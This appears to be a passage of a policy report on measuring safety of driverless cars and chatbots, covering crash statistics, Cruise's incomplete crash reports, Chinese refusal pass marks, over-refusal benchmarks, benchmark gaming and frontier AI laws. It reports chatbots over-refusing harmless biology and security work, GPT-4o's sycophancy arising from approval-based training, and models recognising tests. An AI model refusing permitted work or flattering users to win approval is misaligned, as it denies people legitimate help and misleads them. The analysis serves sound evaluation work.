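| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | −95% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Crashes people would report to police | −68% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Injury crashes | −81% |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | −92% |

The advantage has also lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes when the cars had driven only 7.1 million miles. So far there is no sign of the decay that usually follows when a company advertises a number.

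Results for individual cities are less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35 per cent reduction in reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they cover different outcomes and periods, but a single figure for a city is hard to interpret without knowing which crashes it includes. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers, based on a small sample.

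The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits of the IIHS study. Driverless cars often travel empty, so their injury rate is lower partly because fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Waymo also did not drive without a human driver on freeways during the study period, and 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Neither limit is likely to fully explain a reduction of around 80 per cent on city streets, but the figure should not be applied to freeways or to other companies' cars.

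### Failures without a crash

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times by the end of November 2025, five of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. The cars hit no children, so these incidents did not affect the injury figures. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles through a software update.

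Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. An article on thevergetoday.pages.dev reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Stopping is often the best way to avoid a collision when a car's software cannot interpret the situation. A company that cared only about its crash rate would so have little reason to make its cars stop less often, even if the delays harmed patients in ambulances.

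On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying they had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction site incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

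Under California's rules, an imminent hazard can exist without a crash if a severe injury is substantially likely unless the DMV acts before it can finish investigating. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, and that the halt to freeway rides in California was its second that year.

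### Cruise's crash and its reports to regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A crash count would record this as one injury crash started by a human driver, and would omit that the car made the injuries worse by moving again. An attentive person would have stayed still and looked for the pedestrian.

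The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety by not showing officials the footage of the dragging when they first met. Cruise maintained it had played the full video. The company left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million and separately paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

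Weeks before the crash, Cruise published a study in which its cars, over their first million driverless miles, had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Nobody has shown that this figure was wrong. But nearly all public crash data on driverless cars come from the companies that run them, so a regulator who catches a company hiding part of one crash has reason to doubt its other reports. Outsiders cannot check Cruise's overall rate against the federal data, because it did not have to report its mileage there. IIHS identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate from them.

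### Weighing crashes against other failures

Regulators have much more reason to track the crash rate than they ever had to track disengagements. It measures people getting hurt, which is most of what road safety is about, and the simplest way to improve it is to hurt fewer people. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, while the known school-bus violations and freeway incursions injured nobody. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses millions of times a year in the United States. A fair comparison would require the number of violations per bus encountered, which a list of incidents does not provide.

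A low average crash rate can still hide a fault that every car in the fleet shares. Most human drivers will not repeat one driver's mistake in misreading a closed lane, but cars running the same software may repeat it until the company corrects it. Three of Waymo's cars, for example, entered the same closure. Such a fault might injure nobody for months and then kill several road workers in one night, and the danger would not show up in the crash rate beforehand.

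The injury data are strong enough to justify letting Waymo operate on city streets, and a regulator who shut down the whole service over the school buses would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. The data provide little evidence about freeway safety, because Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. The DMV's decision to close freeways to Waymo but not city streets therefore fits the evidence well.

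### American and British rules

US federal law does not require NHTSA to approve a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well the software drives. NHTSA then relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It can seek a recall over a defect that creates an unreasonable risk even if nobody has been hurt, as the school-bus case shows.

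NHTSA designed the crash reports mainly to find defects, so they have serious gaps as a measure of safety. Companies do not have to include their mileage. Until a change in 2025, they also had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, which made their numbers hard to compare with police records. IIHS wants a national system that records crashes and mileage in a standard form. Without one, the public can calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, but not for most of its competitors.

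States decide who may operate on their roads, and California combines more measures than the federal government does. Besides meeting mileage requirements, a company must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. California also sets time limits for conduct that crash counts don't cover. A company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

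The reports of stuck cars also fill part of the gap. For each one, a company testing without a driver must report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on railway tracks. The DMV can respond to a problem by limiting a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather conditions instead of imposing a full suspension.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised only if it can drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Passing a stopped school bus in Austin would count against a car under the second part of such a test, even with no child nearby. The act also makes it a crime in certain circumstances for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, which addresses the kind of conduct for which Cruise lost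 its permits. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

The act also requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This benchmark is more demanding than Waymo's comparison with all drivers, which includes drunk and distracted ones who raise the human crash rate. A regulator cannot simply recalculate the comparison for careful drivers, because crash records may identify a drunk driver but mileage statistics do not show how far people drive while sober and attentive. British officials will therefore have to estimate the benchmark or judge whether cars meet it from other evidence, such as how a car handles particular situations in tests.

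## Refusal rates and benchmark scores for chatbots

Chatbots have no statistic comparable to the crash rate for cars, because most of the harm they might do happens in private conversations or on other people's computers, where nobody counts it. Regulators and companies therefore test the chatbot itself, usually by asking it a set of questions and counting the answers they consider safe. China has set numerical pass marks for such tests.

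### China's pass marks

A company that registers a generative AI service with the Chinese authorities must submit a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out what the assessment must contain. A national standard with the same title and nearly the same tests, the State Administration for Market Regulation's GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

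Both documents list 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

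The company builds three banks of test questions and samples from each at random:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

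The 2024 document makes all three pass marks mandatory. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent mark in its main text but moves the two refusal limits to an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others.

The bank of questions to refuse has to cover only the first two groups of risks, which make up 17 of the 31 types, so a company does not have to check whether its model refuses to help someone steal trade secrets or invade a neighbour's privacy. Those risks appear only in the largest bank, which has the lowest pass mark. The bank of questions to answer must include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. This makes it harder for a company to have its chatbot avoid Chinese politics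 altogether. But the bank does not have to include chemistry or computer security, so a chatbot that refused routine questions about either could still pass.

None of the 31 types explicitly mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though a catch-all for content prohibited by law may cover some requests for help with an attack. TC260 advised companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no questions or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice.

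Two companion standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation, issued in April 2025, supplement the tests. *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the labelling of training data, and *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, available in draft, covers the data itself. Both deal with what goes into a model, so they do not fill the gap on dangerous capabilities.

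The largest weakness is that the company writes its own questions, so it can meet both refusal limits by choosing questions that are easy to recognize as forbidden or acceptable. The 2025 standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the official assessment reuses those questions, the score will show how well the model handles familiar questions. Both documents call for monthly updates to the banks, which reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

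### Why a refusal target needs two limits

A chatbot that refused every question would satisfy a rule that required only a high refusal rate for forbidden questions. The limit on refusing acceptable questions prevents this. It also means that a model has to tell the two kinds of question apart to pass, because one that refused at random would refuse about the same share of both banks.

Suppose two models take the Chinese refusal tests:

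| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions refused | 294 of 300 (98%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| Acceptable questions refused | 60 of 300 (20%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |

On the first row alone, A looks safer. With both limits, B passes and A fails.

The difference is much larger in use, because most questions are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 questions are forbidden, A answers 2 of them and B answers 4. But A also refuses 19,980 harmless questions, and B only 2,997. Choosing A therefore prevents two bad answers but causes about 17,000 more unnecessary refusals. That is not worth it if the bad answers are insults, but it might be if they are instructions for making a biological weapon. A single pair of limits for all 17 types of risk cannot reflect how much the harm varies between them.

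### Over-refusal in current models

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. The first benchmark for it, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories. It showed that models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. OR-Bench extended the method to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that safer models tended to over-refuse more.

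This suggests a trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones, but later studies have had mixed results. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models, many of them small or old, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 per cent of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.7 per cent of the toxic ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no correlation among 72 models, but *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found a strong link between safety and over-refusal among 24.

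These results are compatible. Making a model more cautious usually increases both kinds of refusal, but models also differ in how well they recognise harm. The correlation in any study depends on whether its models differ more in caution or in their ability to recognise harm.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The wording of a task stayed much the same while the target changed, for example from an ordinary human protein to one from the tuberculosis bacterium to a bacterial toxin. They call the most dangerous version "dual-use" because the same work could serve medicine or a weapon. As a check, they also wrote 15 openly harmful requests. They ran every prompt five times on each model.

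| Share of prompts refused | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Kimi refused the most overall but hardly distinguished between harmless and dual-use targets. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes them by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless prompts from its rate for dual-use ones. Kimi's gap was 4 percentage points and Grok's was 79, the widest of all, although Grok ranked only seventh by total refusals.

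The measure assumes that a good model refuses dual-use prompts, which is debatable, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote. Gemini scores poorly on this measure, with a gap of 13 points, but it refused nearly all the openly harmful prompts. Whether a model would meet the Chinese limits of 95 and 5 per cent depends heavily on which questions count as forbidden. Of the 19 models, only Gemini and Grok would pass if the limits applied to the openly harmful and the harmless prompts, and none would pass if they applied to the dual-use and the harmless prompts.

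Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a company can raise a model's refusal rate with little measurable benefit. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of which were harmless. The extra refusals may stop attacks that the benchmark does not include, but they also hinder researchers doing legitimate work. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models cited the same safety policy, so a separate filter may have caused many of them. The results therefore describe the service that customers use, which may be more cautious than the underlying model.

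Later in 2026, Anthropic's models still refused many requests in biology and computer security. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 37 of 100 benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between them better, refusing 71 and 18. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments, Claude Fable 5 had a refusal rate of 80 per cent and its successor, Fable 5.1, had a rate of 41 per cent. The rate was 64 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 41 per cent for Opus 5.5. The stated reason for nearly all these refusals was a restriction on cyber content. The rates count every refusal, warranted or not, so they are only an upper limit on over-refusal, but they fell sharply from one version to the next.

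Refusals can also distort tests of ability. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 came last of four models on several benchmarks when refusals counted as wrong answers, and first when they were left out. On a set of medical exam questions, it missed 258, including 215 that all three other models answered correctly.

Over-refusal is much rarer in some other settings. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9 per cent of 340 safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4 per cent. Models refused far more often when a prompt involved role-play or the privacy of fictional characters, so a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse particular users often.

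Even counting refusals takes judgement. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic classifier recorded some Claude answers to dangerous prompts as compliance, although they gave no harmful help and directed the user to support services. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI models used as judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about which answers were harmful. The first Chinese pass mark, which depends on deciding whether an answer contains any of 31 risks, is therefore probably harder to apply consistently than the limit on refusing acceptable questions.

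### Safety scores that follow capability

Besides refusal tests, there are safety benchmarks for truthfulness, knowledge of ethics, bias and resistance to attack. A company can improve its score on some of these just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between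 each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
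| CrowS-Pairs | Absence of social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to distinguish from ability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability or training compute.

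The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model knows how likely it is to be right, so it is correct on 70 per cent of the answers in which it has 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of this, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose that one model always states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is

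0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

A model that assigns 100 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 95 per cent of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is only 0.05 (lower is better) because it makes few mistakes. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration error.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer in that respect, however its developer achieved it. The problem for a regulator is that every new generation of models would pass such a test without any additional safety work. Greater capability also brings more knowledge that is useful for weapons, so a regulator whose rule relied on TruthfulQA could see steady progress while that danger grew.

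The exact correlations probably no longer apply, since the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the best open models of early 2024. Across that range, capability is bound to account for much of the variation. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that the makers of each new safety benchmark measure and publish its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck it as training methods change.

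Later work found that a combined safety score can also mix unrelated qualities. Deniz and colleagues compared model rankings based on the average of nine established safety tests with rankings based on newly generated prompts. The two rankings put any given pair of models in the same order only about half the time, no better than chance. Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, and two measured whether their answers contained harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the agreement to about five pairs in six.

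The established tests had also become too easy, with average scores above 97 per cent on some. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the smallest model handled 93.8 per cent of the new prompts safely and the largest 85.5 per cent, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 on the established tests. The method favours prompts on which models disagree, so it exaggerates the differences that users would notice. Even so, the results show that a near-perfect score on an old test is weak evidence of how a model will handle new prompts.

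### Choosing the best of many scores

A company can also raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The Arena measures what people like rather than safety, but the same method would also raise scores on a safety test.

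The Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the three months before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Submitting several versions of a model and choosing the highest scorer helps a company even if the versions are equally good, because scores vary randomly. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so the gain from choosing among them can be larger. Two variants of a bigger model scored 1,097 and 1,059,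 with nine models between them. A company choosing among such variants may release one that people do prefer, but its score will still be inflated compared with that of a rival allowed only one attempt.

A company that tests more private versions also receives more of the visitors' questions, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks.

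Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives. They also published their own private tests with everyone else's. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

The Chinese refusal test is open to the same kind of selection. Suppose a model refuses 93 per cent of the forbidden questions in a very large bank, below the required 95 per cent. It would still pass about one time in ten when tested on a random sample of 300. A company that drew ten samples and reported the best result would have about a two-in-three chance of passing, without changing the model or falsifying an answer.

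### What makes a published test informative

Models can sometimes recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Despite these faults, published tests are usually better than the alternative, which is often a company's unsupported assurance that its model is safe. They are cheap and measure different companies' products on the same scale. Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models using the same access that paying customers have, and did not need any company's permission. Developers had been advertising lower rates of over-refusal, but there had been no shared evidence to check those claims for scientific work.

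Even a crude test can identify a very unsafe model. Three of the 19 models refused only one of 75 openly harmful requests, counting repeated attempts. Luck or disagreement about wording could not plausibly raise that to a 95 per cent refusal rate. A pass mark therefore works best as a minimum standard and is much less useful for deciding whether a model that scores 99 per cent is safer than one that scores 97 per cent.

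A pass is more meaningful if an independent body writes the questions, keeps them secret and replaces them regularly, because a company then cannot train on them or choose easy ones. The company should also have to register each attempt in advance and report all the results. Testers should include harmless questions from fields where over-refusal is likely, such as biology and security, and report results separately for each type of harm, so that a good score on politeness cannot offset a bad score on weapons. They should test the service that customers will use, including its filters, and have people read a sample of the answers to check the automatic grading.

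Outsiders cannot tell whether hidden test questions are fair. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks that arise when evaluators conceal part of their methods. As a partial solution, Weidener and colleagues withhold their 15 openly harmful prompts but publish the rules for choosing them, each model's results and a digital fingerprint of every prompt. An auditor who obtains the prompts through approved channels can then judge whether they are fair and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has changed them since the test.

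## Laws that define AI risk as catastrophe

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to manage the risk of catastrophe, but leave discrimination, privacy and users' mental health to other laws. China's safety standard for chatbots has almost the opposite gap, since it barely addresses weapons and cyberattacks.

### What the three states count as a catastrophe

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, contains a definition of "catastrophic risk" with two parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

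- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the casualties and damage, but the act requires both. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute.

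The list of conduct narrows the definition at least as much as the numbers do. Suppose a hospital relied on a model that miscalculated a drug dose, and 60 patients died. The deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 people, but the act would not cover the case because the model would not have helped to make a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control.

The duty to report incidents is somewhat broader. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, a theft of the model's parameters that leads to an injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. But most of the act's other duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must summarise those assessments in its report on a new model, but it can comply in full without testing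 the model for anything else.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three "virtually identical". New York's original bill was narrower in requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final New York text adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Without that clause, a fall in share prices alone could have met the billion-dollar threshold.

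The states differ more in how they might revise the definition. California's annual review covers which models and developers the act should regulate, but not which harms. New York's annual report, due from 2028, and Illinois's, due from 2029, can recommend changes to any part of the law, so officials there can point out anything important the definition omits.

### The European code's longer list

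The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code specifies four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- **Weapons:** helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people becoming unable to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
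- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The code sets no minimum number of deaths. Its list of systemic risks includes manipulation, which the American lists do not. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. If a developer judges a systemic risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

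This wider duty may not cover a chatbot that harms users in distress. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot does not need such capabilities to flatter a user or encourage a delusion. A developer could therefore consider the risk to mental health, as the code requires, and conclude that it is not systemic.

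The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They asked the Commission to state that the chapter's duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

### From a definition to a release decision

OpenAI adopted its own narrow definition before any of the three states passed a frontier law. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April 2025, sets out how the company tests for "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, a far higher threshold than California's.

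OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a realistic threat of harm on that scale. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualified, each with two thresholds:

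| Category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack |
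| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Under the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against severe harm before it releases a model that crosses a High threshold. For self-improvement, the framework lists tighter security as the safeguard. If a model crosses a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. No other capability could stop a release under this framework, though OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers many lesser harms.

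The same update removed persuasion from the framework. Under the first version, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

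In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has a role but denied that this excused OpenAI. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or handle it through its ordinary usage rules.

The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable makes it hard for persuasion to qualify, even if the harm is very large. Political manipulation may work slowly, and people can sometimes reverse it, for example by exposing a campaign.

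European rules brought the subject of manipulation back, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, covers all four risks the code specifies. For weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, it describes three tiers of capability and says that OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm before release. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

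OpenAI may be right about influence operations, which depend on how a group uses many accounts over time. But the code calls for measurable tiers for each specified risk and allows other criteria only for unlisted risks. The public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have told the EU's AI Office more. The summary also paraphrases California's threshold as more than 50 fatalities, leaving out serious injuries, though only as an example of the risks it covers.

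### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Ten days after updating the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

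OpenAI's automated tests of the update measured mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, though some covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also checked models that might be at the frontier for the severe risks in its framework. Finally, it gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version.

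The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new model. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impression and released the update.

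Training was part of the cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several scores to decide which answers to encourage. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the combined score is

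score = main + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.25, the honest answer wins by 0.925 to 0.825. If *w* is 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The change comes at a weight of 0.5, and nothing about the two answers has to change for training to start favouring flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

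The trial with users was a weak check on this problem because it relied partly on counting thumbs-ups, and training had pushed the model towards answers that earn them. The expert testers' impressions were more informative because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (inventing false information) as possible reasons to block a release. It also said it would block releases based on testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good, and planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give feedback.

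There is little reason to think that keeping the persuasion category would have prevented the episode, because a persuasion test checks whether a model can change people's minds, and this model's fault was agreeing with them too readily. Frontier laws like those the states later passed would not have caught the problem either, because their lists of conduct do not include flattery.

### Harm spread over many conversations

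*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, published in October 2025, estimates the shares of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The final column multiplies these shares by 500 million, the number of weekly users OpenAI reported six months earlier in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT had grown since then, so the true numbers were probably higher.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
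|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The signs are even rarer as a share of messages, at 0.05 per cent for suicidal intent and 0.01 per cent for psychosis or mania (The Star, 2025).

These figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Many of these people would have been just as distressed without it, and some may have received useful support or a referral to a crisis line. The estimates come from OpenAI, and only OpenAI has access to the conversations.

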